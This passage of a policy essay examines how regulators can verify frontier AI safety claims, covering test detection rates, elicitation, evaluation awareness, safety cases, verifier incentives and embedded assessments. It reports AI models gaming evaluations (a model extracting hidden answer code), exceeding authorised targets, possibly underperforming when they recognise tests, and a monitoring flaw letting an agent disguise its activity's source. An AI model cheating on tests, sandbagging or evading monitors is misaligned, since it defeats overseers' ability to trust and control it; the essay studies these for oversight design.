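Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for human misuse. If the testers are better than a likely attacker at getting the most out of a model, their failure to produce a dangerous result is good evidence that the attacker would fail too. Testers can have advantages that an amateur criminal lacks, such as a version of the model that never refuses, or the chance to train it further for the task. But a foreign intelligence service may be as skilled as the testers, and attackers can do everything the testers did if somebody steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. Testers who find no danger should therefore specify which attackers their result covers. The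 exception doesn't extend to AI systems acting on their own, because a system might use abilities that no human tester found.

### What a clear result is worth

A pass is still evidence that a model is harmless, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how strong that evidence is. In the running example, one model in five is dangerous, so 1,000 models include 200 dangerous ones and 800 harmless ones. Suppose a test flags 60 per cent of the dangerous models and none of the harmless ones. It flags 120 models, and the other 80 dangerous models pass along with the 800 harmless ones. The probability that a model that passes is dangerous is 80/880, or about 0.09, down from 0.2 before the test.

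A test's *detection rate* is the share of dangerous models it catches. If the rate were 50 per cent, 100 of the 200 dangerous models would pass along with 800 safe ones, so the probability that a model that passed is dangerous would be 100/900, or about 0.11. Full oversight is worthwhile when that probability is above about 0.10. The regulator can therefore justify lighter duties only after the better test, even though both developers can truthfully report that their model passed.

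If *p* is the probability of danger before the test and *d* is the detection rate, the probability after a clear result is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]. With *p* at 0.2, this falls below the regulator's cut-off only if *d* is above about 54 per cent. At that rate, a clear result cuts the odds of danger by a factor of about 2.2, the same reduction that a developer's denial would have needed to produce.

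| Detection rate | Probability of danger after a clear result | Better choice after a clear result | Value per model, before the cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.15 | Full oversight | 7.6 |
| 50% | 0.11 | Full oversight | 7.6 |
| 60% | 0.09 | Light oversight | 8.4 |
| 80% | 0.05 | Light oversight | 11.2 |
| 100% | 0 | Light oversight | 14 |

At a detection rate of 60 per cent, the test improves on the default by only 0.8 units per model, so it has to be very cheap. If every developer took the full set of tests, at 5 units each, the tests would need to catch 90 per cent of dangerous models to be worth running. A 1-unit screening test would need to catch about 61 per cent. (Developers who know their models are dangerous may not pay for a test they expect to fail, so tests can also work as a deterrent.)

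False alarms reduce the value further. If the 60 per cent test also flagged one harmless model in ten, the policy would be worth 7.76 units, hardly more than the default.

A mediocre test is much more useful where oversight is light by default, because a test needs a much lower detection rate to justify adding duties than to justify removing them. Suppose a small developer has a 5 per cent chance of having a dangerous model. A clear result changes nothing, because the developer already has light duties, but a bad result justifies full oversight. A 1-unit test with a detection rate of 60 per cent is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 70 − 1 = 1.1 units, and the test would be worth using at any detection rate above about 29 per cent.

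Another test helps only if it catches dangerous models that the earlier tests missed. If two tests each catch half of the dangerous models, and do so independently, a quarter of the dangerous models pass both, and the probability that a model passing both is dangerous is about 0.06. If both tests miss the same models, perhaps because the same team ran them with the same tools, that probability stays at 0.11, the same as after one test.

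The detection rate is not a single known number, though the discussion so far has treated it as one. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) rank dangers on one scale, and the result is the highest level that any test detects. In their model, the further a system is past a threshold, the more likely the tests are to show that it has crossed it. For example, if the tests are equally sensitive at every level and catch 60 per cent of systems one step past the threshold, they would catch 84 per cent of those two steps past it but only 37 per cent of those half a step past it.

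Without tests for more severe dangers, testers are no more likely to catch a far more dangerous system than a slightly dangerous one, and any they do catch will look only slightly dangerous. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend funding tests both near the current frontier and for more severe dangers. They concede that a test's sensitivity is usually hard to measure accurately. One rough guide is how often later testers with better methods found an ability that earlier testers had missed.

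### The right model, with its safeguards off

The detection rate depends partly on what the developer gives the testers. The developer should identify the exact version tested and show that it is the one in use. The developer may also need to repeat the test after retraining the model or connecting it to new systems.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety could differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test. In some cases, safety also fell when the model was given *scaffolding*, software that lets it plan, use tools and work through several steps. The size of the drop varied widely between the six models studied. The paper recommends testing every set-up that developers and their customers intend to use. A regulator could start with the most common set-up and the one that gives the model the most freedom.

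Testers need a version of a model that does not refuse requests if they want to know what it can do, and one with its safeguards on if they want to know whether the product is safe to sell. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, received both the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and what it calls a "railfree" version for its evaluation.

### How hard the testers tried

Developers who sign the EU Code have to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Their methods must match the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it. These methods can include better instructions, extra tools, further training and more computation for each answer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the AI Act itself requires developers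 of the most advanced models to evaluate them.

It is hard to tell from a score whether the testers tried hard enough. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games played without instructions, doesn't test for anything dangerous, but it shows how much a score can depend on the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results under two *harnesses*, programs that pass information between a model and a test. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model retains only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

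| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When scores stop rising, testers may have reached the limit of one set-up while the model can still do much better. With the Standard harness, successive increases in effort from the low setting raised Astra's score by 21, 16, 5 and 3 points. Testers who had only that harness could reasonably have concluded that the model would level off at around 65 per cent, which would have been more than 30 points too low.

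A bigger budget would not have solved the problem either, since the 99.9 per cent run cost less ($18,817) than the 62.7 per cent run ($26,098).

ARC Prize says that the Standard harness compares companies' models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. A regulator worried about misuse should care more about the higher score, because an attacker will use whatever works. To compare two models, it should use the same harness for both. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by the technology news site TNW, describes how people widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which is still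 a very large improvement on Sol's score.

OpenAI had noticed the effect two months before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's low scores puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten more complicated games. Staff studied some of Sol's attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off older moves as the game went on. When they changed both settings, Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

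OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate, because a low score made its product look weak. A developer has no such reason when its model does badly on a test of biological weapons skills, since that result could save it 8 units of oversight costs. Its engineers may accept the low score in good faith without investigating. A simple remedy would be to require developers to test for dangerous abilities with any harness and settings they use to score well on the benchmarks they advertise.

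### Fixing the score and the threshold in advance

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the regulator also has to settle the scoring rules before the test. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one software task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

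| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a law imposed full oversight on models with a time horizon above 50 hours, Sol would fall below the threshold under METR's usual method and above it under the other two. A developer that could choose the method after seeing the results could therefore decide whether full oversight applied to its model.

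None of the three methods is clearly right. Someone who wants to know how well Sol does ordinary software work should count cheating as failure. But a model that gets at the hidden parts of a test has shown a skill that a cybersecurity official would want to know about. Discarding the attempts, which may seem neutral, left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. The regulator should choose the main method beforehand, based on the danger it is worried about, and ask for the other results as well.

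METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. The conclusion may well be correct, but it depends partly on the developer's own scores.

A score also needs a threshold to compare it with. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol and two cheaper versions as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. OpenAI defined these levels itself. Where a legal duty depends on a level, the regulator should define that level.

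The questions in a capability test have to be about as hard as the threshold requires. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a model in which a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the systems being tested. If the questions are so hard that every system fails, the test will clear the dangerous ones along with the rest. Questions easy enough for every system to pass don't show which ones deserve more scrutiny. As AI systems improve, a fixed test becomes less informative, and few experts can write questions hard enough to replace the old ones.

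Test questions also leak into training data. Esposito and Zhang recommend publishing how a test works but protecting the questions still in use. Protecting them matters even more when a test determines legal duties, because a developer that has seen the questions could prepare its model to score higher or lower, whichever suits it.

### When a model recognises the test

Even careful testers may get a misleading result if the model recognises the test and underperforms. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of one model's internal activity that were consistent with recognition on about 26 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark, against under 1 per cent of real conversations. The measurements don't show how often the model behaved differently as a result. Recognition also depends on the test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's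 AI Security Institute, found that models could barely tell the institute's ordinary test tasks from real coding sessions. But when asked to pick out tests, two of the models could identify those that checked whether they would sabotage research. The institute says this somewhat complicates its results.

A success is good evidence of ability even if the model recognised the test, but a clear result is less reassuring if models can recognise the test and underperform. Suppose that the test in the running example would normally catch 60 per cent of dangerous models, but a fifth of those it would catch recognise it and underperform. The detection rate falls to 48 per cent and the probability of danger after a clear result rises from 0.09 to about 0.115, so the regulator should keep full oversight. The same models may also underperform in other tests, in which case more testing adds little.

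Very good test results are hard to interpret. OpenAI built a test, informed by the Hugging Face break-in, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, as OpenAI believes, or it may be better at recognising this kind of test. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that never misbehaves in 100 attempts could still have a true misbehaviour rate as high as 3 per cent.

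METR found Sol's visible faults reassuring in one respect, because they suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed worse ones. It says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation can't determine whether that has happened, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

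*The Evaluation Differential* proposes that developers restrict their safety claims to what the evidence supports. For example, a developer could claim that its model did not attack the control system under the stated test conditions, but not that it would never do so in use. The regulator can then decide whether the narrower claim is enough to meet the duty in question.

### Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked a dangerous ability

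Developers can combine test results into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind claimed that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic *situational awareness*, meaning some understanding of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. It then used tests on simplified tasks to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

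*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did not reliably show the abilities needed for scheming on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use, which is the claim that a decision about oversight depends on.

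The reviewers called the support weak for several reasons. The awareness tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested, and DeepMind had no proof that the model had not underperformed. The reviewers declined to publish numerical estimates because they would have been too subjective. That is understandable, but a regulator deciding whether to lighten a developer's duties needs at least a rough idea of whether "weak" support cuts the odds of danger by more than the necessary factor of 2.2.

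Apart from the scores, the case left three terms unclear. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "the AI model" included memory, tools and other software. The case covered "internal deployment" but did not specify whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android.

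The reviewers also doubted that a model would need stealth to do severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. Knight's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and both incidents were accidents, so they are not evidence that a model would cause such harm deliberately. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one change can pass ordinary controls and cause enormous damage.

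A test result that shows no danger also goes out of date. According to Barrett and colleagues, the document that accompanied Gemini assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will stay below the danger level. This relies on warning signs appearing well before the danger. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap may be shorter than the interval between tests, or that the warning signs and the danger may appear together. DeepMind is also working to make its models more aware of their situation because that makes them more useful, but this steadily undermines its own argument. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what evidence would invalidate it.

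The review was demanding, and in some ways harsher than the safety case deserved. Barrett and colleagues judged the case as support for deploying the model, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or published it as research. They had little contact with the company, and they set out to find faults, as safety reviewers often do. They also praised DeepMind for releasing its tests and admitting some of the argument's weaknesses. Most developers are less clear about such weaknesses in their public safety arguments. A regulator could save months by refusing to review any safety case that does not define the system, the use, the harm and the expiry date.

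### Which rules a regulator can enforce from outside

Some rules are hard to enforce even with good tests because of how lawmakers wrote them. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask which requirements a regulator can enforce if it sees only a system's outputs. In their model, a company pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence caps the company's earnings according to its test results. The regulator wants every company that meets the requirement to expect a profit, and every other company to expect none and stay out.

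Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists only if every random mixture of failing systems also fails and, roughly, borderline cases count as failures. (Formally, the set of failing results must be convex and closed.) If both conditions hold, the regulator can build the menu from standard statistical tests.

A company can run several models behind one service and choose at random which one answers. Suppose the rule is that a system fails if it gives dangerous help with hacking in 10 per cent or more of attempts. If one model helps in 12 per cent of attempts and another in 16 per cent, any mixture of the two helps in at least 12 per cent and also fails. The regulator can enforce this rule because the company cannot pass by mixing models that each fail.

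Suppose the rule sets the same limit for hacking and for biological weapons. Model A helps in 16 per cent of hacking attempts and 2 per cent of biological ones, while model B helps in 2 per cent and 16 per cent. Both fail because each exceeds the limit in one field. But if the company sends each request to A or B with equal probability, the service helps in 9 per cent of attempts in both fields and passes, even though neither model has changed.

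The regulator can't solve this by redesigning the licence. Under any licence, the mixture's expected earnings are the average of A's and B's. If the entry fee is 15 units and neither A nor B has expected earnings above 15, the mixture can't either, so the company stays out even though its service meets the rule. A licence generous enough to attract the mixture will also be profitable for at least one of A and B. A single model that helps in 9 per cent of attempts in each field has the same problem, because its test results look just like the mixture's.

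Combining requirements can make them unenforceable, even when the regulator could enforce each one separately. A company breaks the combined rule if it fails any part of it, but a mixture of models that each fail a different part may pass every part. Singh and colleagues find a similar problem with rules about how well a system works for its worst-served group of users.

They suggest two ways around it, both with drawbacks. The cautious option is to treat every mixture of failing systems as a failure. In the example, the two rates would then have to add up to less than 10 per cent, so a model that helped in 6 per cent of attempts in each field would meet the original rule but could not profitably enter the market. The other is to replace the combined rule with a limit on the average of the two rates. This limit is enforceable, but it would allow model A, whose average is 9 per cent, onto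 the market despite its help with hacking.

Singh and colleagues tried the approach on software that classifies pictures of birds. In the training data, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by relying on the background instead of the bird. The regulator counted that as a failure. With an entry fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the licence of a model that relied less on the background grew to the cap, while the licence of a model that relied on it more never recovered the fee. This shows that the scheme can work on a small, well-defined problem, but not that it would work on a general-purpose AI system.

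The theorem assumes that companies know how their systems behave and act on expected profit. It also covers only behaviour that appears in the results. If a model underperforms in every test, its results may look exactly like a harmless model's, in which case no licence based on them could distinguish the two.

The regulator has good reason to apply the limits to A and B separately, even though one could argue that the mixture complies because the service as a whole stays under both limits. A criminal who could tell which model was answering would wait for the one that helped. The regulator could apply the limits to each model if it were not confined to outputs. An inspector could use the company's records of which model answered each request to find that there were two models, and then test each one.

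## Choosing who verifies, who pays and what access they get

An inspector checking how many models one service uses needs the developer's records, the skill to interpret them and no reason to please the developer. Few organisations have all three, so a law that requires verification has to settle who does it, who pays them and what they are allowed to see.

### Four kinds of verifier

On-site inspection, which American regulators use at nuclear plants, also exists in banking. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that officials keep a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. They cite Wills (2025), who proposed something similar for frontier AI developers. A supervisor who is in the building every week can follow up on a remark or a strange log entry without knowing in advance what to ask for.

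Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to do all the checking at first. Under the plan in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, accredited private verifiers could eventually help check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Officials would always decide whether that framework is good enough, because that decision also affects what the next rules require. Once enough private verifiers existed, each developer would choose one for each type of risk and the government would assign another. Officials would still do some examinations themselves, both to keep their skills and to have results to compare with the private ones.

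ARI expects a shortage of time to limit the government before a shortage of expertise does. That may be optimistic, because agencies compete with AI companies for the same few specialists, and the plan depends on special funding and hiring powers. Government evaluators are also not independent of politicians, even if they are independent of developers. ARI itself complains that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier releases on unspecified criteria.

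Supporters of licensed private verifiers think officials understand AI less well than developers do and cannot update their rules fast enough. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Clark propose that elected governments decide what outcomes they want, including how much risk to accept in return for economic gains, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these firms, which would compete to find better methods. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, favours a voluntary version, in which a developer that met a private body's heightened standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of its models.

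*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law and AI, objects that developers would typically choose and pay the firms that certify them. A strict firm could then lose business to a lenient one. The government could withdraw the lenient firm's licence, and *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, from Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, accepts that only the government can do this. But if only three firms are licensed, officials may hesitate to withdraw a licence because the other two firms could not take on the extra work.

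Unlicensed auditors chosen by developers have produced much of the outside evidence so far. They are quick to arrange, and a developer may show more to auditors it trusts than to those sent by the state. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that a legal requirement can make it harder for assessors to win the cooperation they need for deeper changes. In the same report, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, many of these organisations are small, which makes them vulnerable to becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess.

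LawAI prefers insurers. An insurer that believes a false claim may lose its own money, whereas an auditor gets its fee either way. An insurer can also justify prevention that no single client would pay for. LawAI gives the example of fireproofing. It protects the neighbours as well as the owner, so a company that insures the whole neighbourhood gains more from it than the owner does.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers currently cannot see which models their clients run or whether promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never built a way to verify such controls. An insurer also cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to distinguish a catastrophe that would bankrupt it from an even larger one. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory disaster-insurance programme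 in which developers pay a fee for each training run, based on effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). The fee could raise money for compensation, but it would not require anyone to check a developer's claims.

| Verifier | Expertise | Independence | Capacity | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators | Good if pay can compete | Independent of developers, exposed to politics | Limited by budgets and hiring | Experienced with classified material |
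| Licensed private organisations | Potentially the best | Weak if developers choose and pay them | Could grow with demand | Staff may carry know-how between clients |
| Auditors the developer chooses | Good, but in few hands | Weakest | Small | Developer controls what leaves the building |
| Insurers | Little so far | Strong up to the limit of their own losses | Plenty of money, few specialists | Clients now show them little |

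Insurers are therefore more promising as customers for verification than as verifiers. They could refuse to cover a developer that has no independent report, but someone else would have to write the report.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether auditors can be honest about the clients who pay them comes from Gujarat, India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires an auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure several pollutants and send a report to the state regulator.

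The scheme had safeguards from the start. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

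Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, over two years. Each of these plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this kind, made unannounced visits, typically ten days later, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these *back-checks*. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

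Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the back-check readings were over it.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
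| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks of particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably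 because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The researchers tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. They thought each change would be weak on its own. Back-checks, for example, do little if a reputation for leniency still wins clients. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. This evidence is weaker, though, because every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time.

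More frequent inspection by the state achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a companion report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), describes another random group of plants, where extra government visits roughly doubled inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from any punishment.

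### What carries over to AI

In the running example, suppose a test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and the regulator gives light oversight to every model that passes. If the verifier is honest, this policy is worth 11.2 units per model before the cost of testing, compared with 7.6 for full oversight of every model.

Under Gujarat's old system, about 44 per cent of readings were really over the limit, and auditors hid roughly 65 per cent of those. If an AI verifier hid the same share of bad results, the detection rate would fall from 80 to 28 per cent and the policy would be worth 3.9 units, so the regulator would do almost twice as well by ignoring the verifier and keeping full oversight. Under the new system, auditors hid about 14 per cent of violations. At that rate, detection would be about 69 per cent and the policy would be worth 9.6 units, so the regulator could justify spending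 up to 2 units per model on testing and verification together. If a verifier hides more than about a third of bad results, even a test this good can't justify lightening duties.

The conflict of interest is much the same in both industries. A developer saves 8 units if the regulator accepts a clean report, so it will favour a verifier likely to write one. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of bond ratings before the 2008 crash, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She thinks companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators, which Anthropic has also endorsed. Someone other than the developer would also have to choose the evaluator, because otherwise the developer could pick the most lenient one and have the pool pay.

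Back-checks may work better for AI than for industrial pollution in one respect. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model for another team to test, while a plant's emissions can change between the audit and the second visit.

The accuracy bonus would work badly for AI verifiers. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants with the same standard procedures, but two honest teams can get different results from the same AI model because they use different elicitation methods. A verifier paid for matching a second team would lose money by finding a danger that the second team had missed. A safer bonus would reward findings of danger that the second team can reproduce, without penalizing the verifier for finding more than that team did.

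Random assignment also requires enough auditors. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year. If only three or four organisations can assess a frontier developer, each will expect to assess the same five large companies again, and the developers will soon know them all. A regulator could reduce this problem by splitting an assessment into parts, such as cyber and biology, and assigning them to different teams.

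Finally, Gujarat's regulator could disconnect plants' utilities, and in the year before the study it had done so at least once to about a tenth of them. Truthful reports gave plants a reason to cut pollution because the regulator might act on them. An honest report on an AI developer will change much less if nobody has the authority to act on it.

### How much a verifier can see

Even an honest verifier can miss a danger if it has too little access to the model. The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to the Code's own terms.

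| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Where it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Black-box: send requests and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Grey-box: also see some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3, "more innovative" | White-box: examine all the internal workings and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

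The information given to evaluators can include details of the training data, the developer's own test results and its safeguards. An evaluator who knows what the developer has already tried can look for what it missed. Evaluators also need time, because in a few days a team can run tests it has already prepared but can hardly design new ones for an unfamiliar model. Some assessments have lasted more than 20 working days, but Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

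Deeper access creates risks for the developer. An evaluator can use word probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and an evaluator given a version that never refuses could misuse it. Charnock and colleagues think developers can control most of these risks with temporary accounts, activity logs, secure reading rooms and interfaces that allow particular tests without handing over the model. These measures take staff time, and some of the technical tools are still slow or awkward to use on frontier models.

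The regulator could base the level of access on what the developer wants to use the result for. A short black-box test may be enough to add duties, but removing them requires a test with a much higher detection rate. A developer that asks for lighter duties should therefore accept white-box access or explain why a weaker test would be enough.

### Evaluators inside the company

The three levels describe access to a model. A verifier with complete access to the model's internal workings might still not know which employees use it, what it can reach on the company's network or who reads the alarms. An *embedded assessment* addresses this by placing outside evaluators inside the developer, with access to staff, systems and records.

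METR carried out the first such exercise at Anthropic in March 2026. One person spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. For instance, an agent could change a single setting to make its activity appear to come from a source that the monitors ignored. METR said this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found that nobody was monitoring the helper agents that other agents start. Anthropic fixed this within a day.

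The second followed the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI in July and August to investigate how its agents had behaved. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend terms that go well beyond these two visits.

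| Design choice | Recommendation | The 2026 assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can do, and whether models pursue the goals their developers intended | Part of one monitoring system at Anthropic; one incident at OpenAI |
| Access | The same as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, with reasons for any refusal | Narrower at OpenAI |
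| Length | Continuous | Three weeks at Anthropic; six days at OpenAI |
| Publication | A detailed report at least every quarter; the evaluator controls the text | OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms |
| Serious findings | Go to a named senior manager, then to the board if unresolved | METR's report describes no formal procedure at Anthropic |

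Continuous assessment suits companies whose systems change from week to week, but the evaluators may grow close to the people they assess. American law restricts certain senior bank examiners from taking paid work with a bank for one year after they have supervised it. Evaluators could follow a similar rule, rotate between companies, or have colleagues outside the developer review their findings. Each of these measures is difficult when so few people are qualified. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators should avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on what they find. A developer could still pay an evaluator a fixed fee and choose a different one the next year.

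The most delicate term is the right to end an assessment. Some agreements might include an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings. This could persuade a hesitant company to take part, but the worst findings would be the least likely to reach the public. Charnock and colleagues suggest that such a clause could still require the parties to disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment. Readers could then draw their own conclusions if no report appeared. A legal mandate should go further and let only the regulator end an assessment early.

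A mandate would also remove a disadvantage of the voluntary approach. A company that invites evaluators in may have to hand the evaluators' notes to a court or see an embarrassing finding in the press, while a rival that keeps them out avoids both. Charnock and colleagues still think developers should start voluntarily now. That is a sensible way to learn how to run these assessments, but the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

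### What the laws and bills provide

Lawmakers have given the choice of verifier to different people.

| Text | Who verifies | Who chooses the verifier | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent third party | The developer | Audits a large developer's compliance every year |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | A licensed private organisation | The developer | Audits the largest developers' risk management and reports to federal officials |
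| California SB 813, as LawAI describes it | A private body accredited by the state attorney general | The developer, if it opts in | Sets standards that earn a shield from some lawsuits |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission | Evaluates a general-purpose model, with power to request access, including to source code |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Internal and external auditors | No regulator can impose one | Voluntary commitments only |

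Illinois requires an audit of whether developers comply with the section of the law on safety frameworks. In ARI's terms, this is mostly a compliance check, so a developer with an unambitious framework could pass by following it perfectly.

California's position is less clear. LawAI wrote that SB 813 failed in the 2026 session. Jefferson Public Radio later reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two laws in September, one on standards for independent verification organisations and one creating a registry of evaluators. The registry law appears to be Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who introduced SB 813, also wrote the standards law, but the broadcaster does not say whether it is a revised SB 813 or whether it protects developers from lawsuits. A registry can help a regulator find evaluators and track complaints about them, but it does not stop a developer from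 choosing the most lenient registered evaluator. Newsom also asked experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators at companies building the most powerful systems, and whether to define an adequate audit.

Connecticut is testing a smaller version of the licensed model. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verification organisations in a multi-year pilot. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not shield it completely. The pilot lets the state compare verifiers before relying on them, if someone rechecks their work.

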